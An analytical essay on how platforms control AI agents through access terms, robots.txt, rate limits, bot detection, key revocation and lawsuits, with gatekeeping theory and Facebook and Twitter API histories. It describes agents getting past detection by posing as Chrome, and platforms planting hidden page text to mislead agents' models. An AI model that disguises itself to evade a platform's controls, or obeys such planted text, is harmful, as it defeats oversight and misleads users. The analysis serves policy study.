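# Platform access terms as a control on autonomous AI agents

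## How AI agents reach platforms and how platforms can refuse them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, towards a goal that a person has set. Nearly all of those actions happen on services that other companies own, such as shops and social networks. Such a service, with its own users, data or transactions, is a platform. Its owner can set access terms, which are contractual rules on who may use the service, how and for what purpose. The owner can also limit the number of requests a visitor makes, or block the visitor. In principle, this gives platform owners a control over agents that requires no new law and no change to the model.

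The user gives the agent its task, the operator builds or runs the agent, and the model provider sells access to the language model the agent runs on. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. How much a platform can do about an agent depends largely on which of these parties it can identify, which depends on how the agent connects.

### One purchase by four routes

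Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular sweater from a particular online shop.

The tidiest way for an agent to reach a platform is through an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, usually with a key that identifies the caller. Shopify, whose software runs online stores for many merchants, offers one for agents. It follows the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open-source standard that *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presents as a common language for shopping software, merchants and payment companies. According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the operator first registers and receives a client ID and a secret. The agent's software exchanges these for a token, a string of characters that expires after 60 minutes, and sends the token with each request. The agent puts an item in a cart, turns the cart into a checkout with the buyer's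 email and delivery address, and then calls the command that submits payment and places the order. If the merchant wants the buyer to review the order first, the reply contains a link instead, and the buyer has to finish on the shop's own page.

Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* bases an agent's access on how well it has identified itself. An anonymous agent can search the catalogue and fill a cart but cannot check out. An agent that signs its requests cryptographically can open a checkout but not complete it. Only an agent using a token with a specific permission can place the order. Requests with a token must also include the buyer's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Shopify accepts no placeholder, so an agent that runs on a timer with no buyer present gets an error. On this route, the platform therefore knows both the operator, which had to register,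 and the customer.

Many shops have no such API. An agent can instead fetch the shop's web pages as a declared bot, which tells the site that it is automated and who runs it. The bot gives this information in the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that, according to MDN's *User-Agent*, lets a server identify the software, its version and its maker. For example, OpenAI documents a bot named ChatGPT-User, which may visit a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Because any program can send the same string, OpenAI also publishes the IP addresses from which the bot connects. A site can check a request's address against that list to confirm that the bot is OpenAI's, but the check doesn't identify the user.

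This route also doesn't usually get as far as a purchase. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically retrieve pages with simple requests, without running the page's scripts or clicking on anything. A bot that works this way can report the price of the sweater but can't buy it.

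An agent needs a real browser to click and fill in forms, and its operator can run one on its own servers, controlled by the model. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison sent OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to a web page that logged the incoming request. *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) reports that the user-agent string was the ordinary one for Chrome on a Mac, although another line in the same request gave the system as Linux. The request also carried the address chatgpt.com and a cryptographic signature, which any site can check against a public key that OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's current cloud browser signs its requests in the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can recognise this traffic and let it in, and they can use the same method to block it.

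Signing is voluntary, though. AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* shows that it can be turned on or off in Amazon's cloud browser for agents. Without a signature, the shop sees a Chrome browser connecting from a data centre or, with some operators, from what looks like a home connection. Even a valid signature identifies only the company that runs the browser. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* treats this as the main difference from older bots, each of which did one job for one company. The shop learns who wanted the sweater only when the agent logs in to an account or enters a delivery address.

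The last route puts the agent in a browser on the user's own device. Examples are Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome. Educated Guesswork's blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how they work. The browser sends the user's instruction and the page's contents to a model on the provider's servers. The model sends back an action, such as a click, and the browser performs it. Every request to the site therefore comes from the user's own machine. If the agent shares the user's cookies (the small files that keep a person logged in), the request also comes from inside the user's account. Comet sends Chrome's user-agent string, which isn't necessarily deceptive, since several small browsers do the same to stop sites from serving them broken pages.

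When an agent works through a customer's own logged-in browser, the platform can identify the customer exactly, but it can't tell from the IP address, user-agent string or account that an agent is present, or who made it. This is awkward for the platform because the agent can do everything the customer can, including viewing order history and using stored payment cards, and because any refusal affects a paying customer.

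### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Platforms have six ways to refuse AI agents. Access terms and robots.txt only state what the platform wants. Rate limits, bot detection and revoking access block requests. A lawsuit can force a company to stop sending requests, but it doesn't block them directly.

Access terms don't block agents by themselves, because a server responds the same way whether or not an agent complies. Amazon's Conditions of Use, for example, require agents to identify themselves, but according to Amazon, Comet kept shopping on its site while identifying itself as Chrome. The terms become useful later, when a platform needs grounds to close an account or sue.

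The file robots.txt puts a similar wish into a form that software can read. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, turned it into a formal standard. It sits at a fixed address on the site and consists of groups. Each group starts with the name of a bot, or with an asterisk for all bots without a group of their own, and continues with the paths that the bot may or may not fetch. A shop that wanted to keep OpenAI's bot away from its checkout pages would write:

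```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /checkout/
```

A bot looks in a site's robots.txt file for the group of rules under its own name and compares the page it is about to fetch against the paths listed there. If several rules match, the bot follows the longest one, and if none matches, it may fetch the page. The bot's own software does all of this, and the site's server only supplies the file. The Robots Exclusion Protocol warns that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". It advises owners who want real control to use something like a password, and notes that listing a private path in a public file tells everyone where it is.

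Each operator decides whether its bots follow a site's robots.txt file, and operators disagree. OpenAI says the file's rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts the visit. Perplexity says the same of its equivalent bot, while Anthropic says all three of its bots follow the file, according to Search Engine Journal.

A site's robots.txt file is also a poor guide to which agents its servers admit. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from several thousand of the most popular websites under the names of various AI bots. Of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed a bot that fetches pages on a user's behalf, 62% served it anyway. Of the refusals that such bots met, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt had not disallowed them. The requests came from a university network and only carried the bots' names, so some sites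 were probably rejecting them as suspected impostors.

Rate limits are the mildest control that acts on the request itself. The server counts requests per key, account or network address, and above the cap it returns error code 429, usually with a time to wait. Shopify allows each registered client five requests a second to its global catalogue by default. Anonymous callers have a cap for each address and also share one pool with all other anonymous traffic, so a caller can be refused because others have used up the pool. The caps on checkout calls are tighter than those on cart calls. These limits won't affect an agent buying one sweater, since the purchase takes only a handful of requests, but they can hinder an agent that compares prices across a hundred thousand products or tries to buy up a limited release. An operator with a good reason can also ask Shopify for a higher limit.

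Bot detection covers the technical checks that try to tell automated visitors from people. Chen and colleagues sort the signals into four classes:

- the user-agent string and the other lines that the visitor's software sends about itself;
- the network address and its reputation, including whether it belongs to a bot operator's published list;
- the technical fingerprint, meaning small details of how the software opens an encrypted connection and draws the page;
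- behaviour over time.

A visitor that fails a website's bot check gets an error or a puzzle to solve. Most online shops buy these checks from companies like Cloudflare and Akamai, whose servers sit between a website and its visitors, so one company's default setting can determine whether thousands of sites let an AI agent in.

Detection stops only the requests it correctly identifies as automated, and it has often missed browser agents. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents on a website with a flight-booking task, a shopping task and a discussion forum, protected by Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Six agents finished the tasks, and Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably detected the agent because Manus had identified itself. The experiment did not cover paid products, which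 may well do better.

The same researchers then showed that the agents can be identified by how they use a page. Their mouse pointers jump to a button without crossing the space between, and several paste text into a field all at once. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movement told the seven agents apart from each other and from 56 student volunteers almost without error. Its score fell from 0.999 (out of 1) to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task it had not been trained on, but adding technical details of the browser raised it above 0.93. Operators can presumably train an agent to move a mouse more like a person, so there is no reason to expect these signs to last.

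*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firewall can turn an agent away but has no standard way to indicate what would have been acceptable. The refusal therefore doesn't show an operator who wants to comply how to do so.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a key, account or permission, is far more exact, but it requires something to revoke. On the API route, Shopify can cancel one operator's credentials, which stops that operator's agents from placing orders through the API without affecting anyone else's. A declared bot or a cloud browser that signs its requests has no key for the platform to revoke, so the nearest equivalent is to block its name and addresses. For an agent inside a customer's own browser, the shop can withdraw only the customer's account, and the operator loses nothing directly. Keys also have to be issued, given quotas, monitored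 and replaced when they leak, which Marro and colleagues judge to be too much work for most small websites.

A platform can sue the company that operates an agent even when the platform's servers cannot identify the agent's traffic. Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Litigation is slow and expensive, and it requires a defendant whom the platform can name and a court can reach, so a hobbyist running open-source software at home is a poor target.

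### Dependence on the platform and on the model provider

Besides the platform, the company that provides the agent's model can usually stop the agent too, because the model runs on the provider's servers and the agent has to call it at every step to choose what to click. If the provider closes the operator's account halfway through the purchase, the agent can't finish buying the sweater.

Amazon's lawyer told a US appeals court that Perplexity must be the one shopping, because "everything stops" if the link between Perplexity and the user's computer is cut. Educated Guesswork calls the link an implementation artefact, because Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's machine, and the agent would then work without a connection to Perplexity. That seems technically right, but the smaller model would be less capable, and for now the great majority of agentic browsers rely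 on a hosted model.

An independent operator always reaches its model provider through something like the API route. It has an account and a key, the provider can cap or cancel both, and disguising the agent as Chrome doesn't prevent this. The provider also sees more than the shop does, because it receives the user's instruction and most of what is on the page. When an agent works inside a customer's browser, the model provider may therefore be the only outside company able to know that an agent is there.

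This second control has two weaknesses. First, operators can switch model providers. Fayolle and colleagues ran the same agent, Browser Use, on more than one model, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. A user who wants a sweater from a particular shop can't switch shops in the same way. Second, when the operator is also the model provider, as with ChatGPT, no outside company controls the agent's access to the model.

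### Four effects to look for

The question of whether any of this meaningfully constrains an agent is too vague to test until it is split into four effects. These effects require different evidence and can occur together.

**The act is prevented.** The agent does not buy the sweater by any route. A count of blocked requests cannot show this, because an anonymous agent that Shopify's API blocks at checkout can still open the shop's website in a browser and try to buy the sweater there. A study has to follow the task to its end to show prevention.

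**The act becomes slower or more expensive.** The purchase still goes through, but only after a wait, a puzzle, a fee or extra engineering by the operator. The evidence is the added time or money, which means little without knowing the scale of the activity. A ten-second delay hardly matters to one shopper but can ruin a scheme that depends on ten thousand purchases.

**A registered key or a signature makes the purchase traceable**, so the platform or a court can later connect it to a person or company. Neither stops the purchase at the time, but revoking access or suing requires a name. It also matters whose name it is, because a signature from chatgpt.com leads to OpenAI, while a customer account leads to the user, who may not know what the agent did there.

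**The act moves elsewhere.** In substitution, the agent takes another route into the same shop, its operator finds another model provider, or the user buys the sweater from a competitor. A shop that only wanted agents off its own site may be content with that. For anyone who hoped to limit what agents do in general, it is close to a failure, unless the new route is easier to supervise than the old one, as when an operator gives up a disguised browser and registers for a key. A platform cannot tell from its own logs whether it has prevented an act or displaced it to another shop, because the requests stop in both cases.

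## Theories of when access rules bind

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should hold people such as accountants and lawyers liable for failing to disrupt a client's fraud. They may have no part in the fraud, but they can disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. An online shop is in a similar position towards an AI agent, because the agent can't buy anything there unless the shop's servers accept its requests.

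Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried this work over to the internet. The article lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

- the misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer;
- the gatekeeper has too little private incentive to act;
- the gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers;
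- legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Most platforms that refuse agents do so by choice, not because of a legal duty. The conditions are still a useful checklist for judging what a refusal can achieve.

### Kraakman's conditions applied to platforms

Penalties can deter an identifiable operator with money to lose, so a platform can sue a company like Perplexity as well as refuse its agents access. Penalties do little to deter anonymous operators, so refusing access matters most against them, but they are also the hardest for a platform to recognise. The word "misconduct" is also a problem, because buying a sweater is lawful and often only the shop's own access terms make it wrong to send an agent to do it. In *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) criticised the traditional approach for focusing on the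 misconduct of the people at the gate and neglecting their rights. That criticism has some force for a customer whose agent has only shopped.

Kraakman worried that gatekeepers would have too little reason to act. Platforms have plenty of reason to act, but in their own interest. According to Kadri's *Digital Gatekeepers* (2021), concern for reputation and profit has led platforms to use computer-trespass laws against academics and journalists as well as businesses. A shop has a strong incentive to stop an agent that skips its advertisements, but a much weaker one to stop an agent that pays full price for something the user shouldn't have.

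Governments can close some of this gap by ordering one company to police others. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2021) gives the example of Facebook, which has a public mandate to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards. Such a company must include a right of inspection in its contracts and act on the violations it finds. Van Loo also warns that a badly designed mandate creates a large area of unaccountable authority.

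Reliability is the condition that platforms most often fail. A shop can't prevent the purchase of a sweater that other shops also sell, but a bank can prevent a transfer because nobody else can move the money in an account it holds. Zittrain's history includes a case in which the gatekeeper disappeared. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, and newer file-sharing systems often had no central service to shut down. Running an agent on a user's own copy of a model would similarly remove the model provider as a gatekeeper, but not the platform, since the agent still has to reach the shop or the bank.

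How easily a gatekeeper can detect misconduct depends on how well it knows the visitor. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does. A platform that sees only an unfamiliar browser has to act as a bouncer. If it has issued the operator a key, it can act more like a chaperone by reviewing the operator's past conduct and widening or narrowing the operator's permissions. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties. This harm is high when a platform acts as a bouncer, because customers shopping for themselves also get the puzzles meant for agents.

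A bank should have strong control over agents because it knows its customers and controls the only route to their money, while a shop that sells ordinary goods to anonymous visitors should have little.

### Rate limits as a price

A rate limit applies to each identity separately. An operator who can get more identities can do more, so in practice the limit sets a price. Suppose an identity (an account, a key or a network address) costs *c*, survives *L* days before the platform closes it, and may make *r* actions a day. An operator who uses the whole allowance pays

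$$\text{cost per action} = \frac{c}{L \times r}$$

The limit deters the operator when this cost exceeds the value of the action. Some invented prices show how it behaves:

| Identity | *c* | *L* (days) | *r* (per day) | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap account | $2 | 5 | 1,000 | $0.0004 |
| Verified identity, closed after a day | $200 | 1 | 1,000 | $0.20 |
| Cheap account with a very low cap | $2 | 5 | 2 | $0.20 |

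If a comparison site earns a tenth of a cent from each product price it copies, it makes a profit with the cheap account but not with the verified identity. Buying limited-edition trainers to resell at a profit of $50 is worthwhile in every row of the table.

The last row shows why a platform can't just lower the cap. It would have to limit $2 accounts to two actions a day to make them as expensive to use as verified identities, and ordinary customers would leave. Most of the 500-fold difference between the first two rows comes from the price of the identity, which is a hundred times higher, and the rest comes from closing it five times sooner. Verification burdens every honest person who signs up, while faster closure burdens only the people the platform suspects, so the harm it does depends on how often the platform is wrong.

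The formula is too simple in several ways. An operator with a deadline can't use an identity's whole life. Collecting 100,000 prices in one day takes 100 of the $2 accounts, or $200, which raises the cost per price from $0.0004 to $0.002. *L* and *r* aren't independent, because an account that runs at its cap all day is easier to spot than one that makes thirty requests. The biggest gap is agents that work inside customers' own accounts, because their operator pays nothing for identities and gets another allowance with every new customer.

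### A single consequential act

This arithmetic applies to an operator who wants to act many times. A thief who wants to move $5,000 out of a bank account needs only one transfer, so a daily cap doesn't prevent the theft, whether it is set at 1,000 transfers or one. The thief's cost is *c*, so even the $200 identity costs only 4% of the proceeds.

*Security Without Detection* (2025) finds the same boundary in computer security. It analyses a defence that costs the defender about half a cent and the attacker between $1.10 and $312, depending on the price of computation. The paper concludes that this deters profit-driven attackers who need repeated access, but not one-shot attacks or governments for which another attempt costs almost nothing. It puts a lot of weight on the ratio between the two sides' costs, which is less informative than it looks, because a cost of $1.10 is 220 times the defender's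 but still wouldn't stop anyone who expected to gain $5.

Stopping a single act requires a check on that act. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent plans freely but cannot itself carry out designated high-risk actions. The agent declares what it intends to do, receives a random identifier and a list of required evidence, and collects a signed statement for each item from an independent source. A central hub checks the signatures, identifier and expiry times, and applies a fixed rule. In the software example, an agent can release new code only if separate services confirm that the tests passed, two reviewers approved and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. A bank could similarly require the account holder's confirmation and a check on the recipient.

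The scheme works only if somebody has listed the action as high-risk in advance and nobody has compromised the sources of evidence. An agent can also split a harmful plan into steps that each pass. Collecting the evidence is too slow and expensive for routine actions, so platforms would still need rate limits for those.

### Why platforms might sabotage agents

The calculations so far take the platform's rules as given. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, try to predict which rules platforms will choose. Their argument uses no mathematics and concerns superplatforms, services like Google search and Amazon that are the main gateway to many other companies' products or information. A superplatform makes money by deciding what users see and by collecting data on what they do. An agent threatens both because it goes straight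 to what the user asked for, and the company behind it learns what the user wanted. Advertisers might eventually pay that company instead.

Lin and colleagues consider three ways platforms can respond. A platform can build its own assistant, but Amazon's assistant can't book a taxi, so people with errands across several services will still prefer a general agent. It can restrict its API or charge for it, which stops agents that need the API but not those that click through the site like a person. It can also sabotage agents by placing text or images on the page, for instance in a product description or a background picture, that mislead an agent's model but that people overlook. The agent might then scroll pointlessly or pick a promoted product. The platform would have to do this without knowing which model the agent runs on. Because it can't reliably tell agents from people, it would also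 have to show everyone the same material without anyone noticing. Lin and colleagues don't endorse sabotage, and they regard meeting these requirements together as an unsolved technical problem.

The weakest step is the one from failed API restrictions to sabotage, because it leaves out bot detection, account closures and lawsuits, all of which platforms already use. Platforms may also recognize agents too often for the argument to hold, since Wang and colleagues found that browser agents can be identified by how they use a page.

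The argument also depends on how a platform earns its money. Shopify sells software to merchants instead of selling shoppers' attention, and it has built a checkout interface for agents. That fits the theory, but it also suggests that the theory doesn't cover banks or most shops. Lin and colleagues cite a fall in Google's share of the search market to below 90% as evidence that agents are already drawing users away. But people who gave up search engines for agents would shrink the whole market, not necessarily Google's share of it. When they discuss the prospects for cooperation, they call sabotage a possible outcome, "not an inevitable one", which is a much weaker claim than their title.

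### Who should let an agent into an account

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may use a customer's account. They define a delegation right as the customer's right to have an automated proxy do what the customer may already do, and nothing more. The customer remains the account holder and can revoke the permission.

In this model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each begin by making an investment they can't recover. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds security and infrastructure. They then bargain over the gains. If the platform can refuse agents at will, it can demand a large share once the others have invested. The others anticipate this and invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

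The user, the agent provider and the platform divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Control over access changes only *v*, the value that the user and the provider can produce without the platform's cooperation. *v* is zero when the platform controls access and positive when the user does. For any given investments, switching from platform to user control gains the user and the provider *v*/6 each, while the platform loses *v*/3. If *v* is $60, the user and the provider gain $10 each and the platform loses $20.

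User control also carries risks, because agents can leak private data, overload servers or make fraud harder to spot. The agent's provider can reduce these risks by investing more, but it invests too little because it receives only a third of the benefit. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification, which would guarantee access to agents that meet a published risk standard and let the platform refuse any others. The case for letting users decide is stronger in comparison shopping, where the agent creates much of the value, than in messaging, where an agent reads what other people wrote.

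In the simulations, user control raised the provider's investment only slightly above its level under platform control, and certification raised it much more. The output, cost and welfare figures in the baseline simulation are inconsistent with each other, so only the direction of these results deserves any weight. The best standard also required more investment than access alone would make worthwhile for the provider, so a certification scheme might need subsidies or other incentives.

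The crucial assumption is that *v* is zero under platform control, meaning that blocks work perfectly. In practice they don't always work, as Wang and colleagues' test of Cloudflare's free controls showed. If the user and the provider could still produce $45 of the $60 by evading the block, a legal right to delegate would add only $15 to *v*. This is worth $2.50 to each of them, so most of the effect on investment would disappear.

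The model also has only one platform, so the user can't shop elsewhere. It uses a single number for the provider's investment in both capability and safety, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge. In the model, a provider that spent its money on disguising its browser would therefore count as reducing risk.

### Compliant, indifferent and hostile operators

These theories describe different kinds of operators. Zhang and Xu describe agents that act with the user's authority and within its limits. Lin and colleagues worry about agents that take any open route, and the formula for rate limits fits an operator who only compares costs with gains. All three kinds exist, and access rules affect them differently.

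An operator who wants to comply will follow even a rule the platform cannot enforce, such as a line in robots.txt, as long as they can find and understand it. Making identities more expensive does not make such an operator more compliant and may drive them away. A clear statement of what the platform allows would help more.

Indifferent operators do not particularly want to break rules, but they want the task done and take the cheapest route. Their choice depends mostly on the cost per action and the cost of the permitted route. If registering for a key is cheaper than maintaining a disguised browser, they will register. A platform can therefore get them to comply by making permitted access cheaper or evasion more expensive.

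A hostile operator wants something that the platform would refuse to anyone, such as other people's money or data. It ignores the terms, keeps buying identities as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and never applies for a key under a real name. Checks on individual acts can still work against it, and so can a lawsuit if the platform can find out whom to sue.

Operators can also switch between complying with access rules and evading them. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe an arms race in which platforms often treat all agents as malicious bots and developers put their skill into evasion. If platforms refuse declared agents just as they refuse disguised ones, operators have little reason to keep declaring them.

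A new rule that cuts agent traffic by 80% may hardly reduce harm, because the operators that ignore the rule may account for nearly all of the hostile traffic. A fraudster can also give instructions to a respectable company's agent, so an operator's compliance doesn't guarantee that its users mean well.

### Self-interest and security

The main objection to letting platforms decide on agent access is that they will exclude agents to protect their advertising and their own assistants, and use security as an excuse. Pattison and colleagues argue that if a person may use a service, an agent with that person's authority is just another means of using it, like a different browser. They would let platforms restrict agents to prevent fraud, excessive load, dangerous purchases or violations of other people's privacy, and in exceptional cases to reserve a space, such as a support group, for humans.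 They would not let a platform block agents to lock in its customers or favour its own agent.

Platforms can reasonably reply that an agent in a logged-in account may be able to spend the customer's money, and that automated use can weaken the signals that reveal fraud. Agents can also generate heavy traffic. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much as a person. That figure comes from interested parties, and Pattison and colleagues attribute most of today's automated load to bots that collect training data.

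Both motives can lie behind the same rule, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the rule is unjustified. Comparing the rule with the harm it is meant to prevent is more useful. Pattison and colleagues would require a restriction to advance its stated aim, be the least restrictive way of doing so, and have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Lin and colleagues similarly ask whether a restriction is narrowly aimed at a demonstrable risk, or quietly impairs rival agents while exempting the platform's own.

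If agents load too many pages, a rate limit on each account may solve the problem, and a ban would be excessive. A ban on outside agents at checkout is harder to judge when the platform's own assistant can still buy, as in the similar dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. This looks like favouritism, but the platform can inspect its own assistant's records and correct its errors, which it can't do for outside agents. Evidence that outside agents cause more fraud even when they identify themselves would strongly support the ban.

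Advertising is the hardest case. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad blockers, which users may lawfully install. But the right to install an ad blocker doesn't oblige a site to serve people who use one, so the comparison supports a user's freedom to send an agent more than a platform's duty to admit it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a three-way conflict: publishers want agents to show their advertisements, agent companies earn nothing from showing them, and users prefer answers without them. The paper suggests either sharing the revenue, which would take a separate agreement between every publisher and every agent company, or a legal duty to carry the advertisements, just as some television companies must carry certain channels. Without such an arrangement, a site that depends on advertising has a reason to block agents however safe they become.

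### Agents that answer to users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, focus more on whom agents work for than on who may refuse them. They expect that, by default, dominant internet companies and firms trying to replace them will control the most successful agents, and that these agents will deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They propose agent advocates instead, which would act only for their users and could run on users' own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

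Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict agent advocates however they can, so they suggest that regulators stop platforms from blocking agents that use the ordinary website, and perhaps require APIs for authorised agents. They also want public support for open models, which users or small companies can run themselves, so that advocates don't depend on the goodwill of a large AI company.

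This would weaken both companies that can stop an agent today. The platform would lose much of its power to refuse the agent, and there might be no outside model provider to cut the agent off. Kapoor and colleagues would replace some of this control with credentials that record an agent's capabilities and tools and link it to an accountable person or company. They would also set up clearinghouses, modelled on online payment systems, to secure transactions between agents, watch for fraud and collusion, and offer a remedy when something goes wrong. Others might refuse to deal with an agent that lacks credentials.

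A clearinghouse has the same weakness as a shop under Kraakman's reliability condition, because it can stop only the agents that have to go through it. If agents did have to go through it, the company running it could dictate terms to people who couldn't avoid it, even if it did only one job. Kapoor and colleagues cite that narrow role as the reason they don't think clearinghouses would become the new platforms. They also concede that agent advocates don't address malicious use and may even embolden malicious actors. An agent that is loyal only to its user will help that user commit fraud unless something outside the agent stops it.

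## What happened when platforms closed their APIs

Facebook, Twitter and Reddit each spent years encouraging outside developers to use their APIs, then withdrew much of that access. Most of the developers' software was simpler than an AI agent. It displayed posts, published them on a schedule or collected them for study, following steps a programmer had set in advance. But it depended on the platforms as agents do, and when access ended, the developers had to comply with the new terms, pay, leave the platform or look for another way to reach it.

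### Facebook: friends' data, then posting

Until 2014, people who installed a Facebook app could give it their friends' information as well as their own, without asking the friends. In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version of its API without this feature and gave existing apps a year to move to it. *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018) describes the change as letting people decide for themselves what they shared with apps. Facebook told the US Congress in 2018 that it had given 61 companies extra time to move.

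Facebook's change in 2015 stopped new collection but did not remove the data that apps had already copied. The maker of a personality quiz had passed such data to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign. This became a scandal in 2018 and involved some 87 million people, according to Quartz.

Facebook restricted access further in April 2018, when *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) set out nine changes. Until then, for instance, an app could ask users for details of events they were hosting or attending, including private ones, which also revealed information about the other guests. Apps that let people log in with their Facebook accounts lost much of their access to users' photos, posts and likes.

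Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) made the change most relevant to agents by withdrawing the permission that let apps publish posts as the logged-in user. New apps could no longer get it, and existing apps lost it on 1 August. Apps also lost the ability to answer event invitations on a user's behalf. WordPress.com, a blogging service that had been posting its customers' new articles to their Facebook profiles, told them it could now post only to Pages, the public profiles meant for businesses and organisations. Some bloggers gave up automatic posting, and others set up a Page, where Facebook wanted such posts to go.

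Facebook's servers check an app's permissions on every request, so developers couldn't simply ignore this rule. They could still have written a program to control a logged-in browser, but in 2018 that was a lot of work to save bloggers a few clicks, and the program would have broken whenever Facebook rearranged its pages.

The 2018 restrictions also affected academics. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the restrictions removed every way to collect Facebook data systematically under the company's terms. Researchers could still use CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following public posts from larger pages, until the company shut it down in 2024.

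### Twitter: rival apps and free access

Twitter was still loosening its API restrictions in 2021. In January, it gave approved academics free access to its full archive, with a cap of 10 million posts a month, according to X's *Changelog* (Twitter was renamed X in July 2023). In November, it deleted the terms that had restricted apps from reproducing its core features.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following January, apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific, which people used in place of Twitter's own app, stopped working. Twitter said that it was "enforcing long-standing API rules" but didn't say which ones. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter changes developer agreement to ban third-party clients* (2023) reports that Twitter added an explicit ban a few days later. It is unclear which long-standing rule Twitter meant, since it had deleted its restrictions on such apps 14 months earlier.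 This made no practical difference, because revoking an app's API key cuts off its access whether or not the contract allows it.

Tweetbot's makers got the app running again with different keys, and Twitter soon revoked those too. Twitterrific shut down. Tweetbot's makers released a similar app for Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, but most of their customers' contacts stayed on Twitter.

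Twitter next ended free access to its API. Musk gave bots as the reason and said that charging at least $100 a month would "clean things up greatly" (Stokel-Walker, 2023, *Twitter's API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots*). Twitter missed its February deadline and cut off free access in April, a week after announcing its prices. Engadget's *Twitter shut off its free API* reports that the cut-off broke many apps and websites whose developers had received no warning.

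*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) puts the earlier free allowance at two million recent posts a month for anybody. The new prices, as Mimizuka and colleagues and the developer of the Reddit app Apollo reported them, look like this next to the old allowances:

| Access | Posts a month | Price a month | Price per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before 2023 | 2 million | free | free |
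| Approved academics, before 2023 | 10 million | free | free |
| Cheapest paid tier, 2023 | 10,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Middle tier, 2023 | 1 million | $5,000 | $5 |
| Enterprise, 2023 | 50 million | $42,000 | $0.84 |

The smallest customers paid about 12 times as much per post as the largest. An academic who had been using the full free allowance now needed the enterprise tier, which cost about half a million dollars a year.

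### Whether charging reduced the bots

An API fee raises costs only for operators who use the API. Someone who runs an earthquake-alert bot has a key in their own name and will get the bill. A spammer can avoid the fee by opening fake accounts and posting through the website or phone app. So there was reason to doubt Musk's prediction from the start, but there is very little data to test it.

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They searched for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike by using the same hashtags in the same order, reposting the same unusual items, or being active at almost the same times. Each test picked out roughly 4,000 accounts from about 3.1 million. None of the three groups became significantly less active after Musk bought the company. Hickey and colleagues also ran random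 samples of 100 accounts through Botometer, a program that scores how much an account behaves like a bot, and the scores were higher after the purchase.

These results contradict Musk's claim to be beating the bots, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the API fee. The study compares the months before and after October 2022, and free access ended in April 2023, so only about the last nine weeks of data cover the time after the change. In the same period, Twitter lost most of its staff, including many who had worked on safety, and language models that could write convincing spam became widely available. If the fee removed some bots, others could easily have replaced them. Hickey and colleagues disclaim any causal conclusion.

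Twitter's changes also made bots harder to measure. Hickey and colleagues lost API access halfway through their study and had to cut their sampling from 25 minutes of posts a day to five. *Social Bots* (2023) reports that researchers cancelled or suspended projects, including studies of spammers and bots. Botometer, which ran on Twitter's API, shut down as a live service. In December 2022 Twitter had also stopped providing the field that named the app behind each post, one of the few public signs of whether a post came from a phone or a scheduling program.

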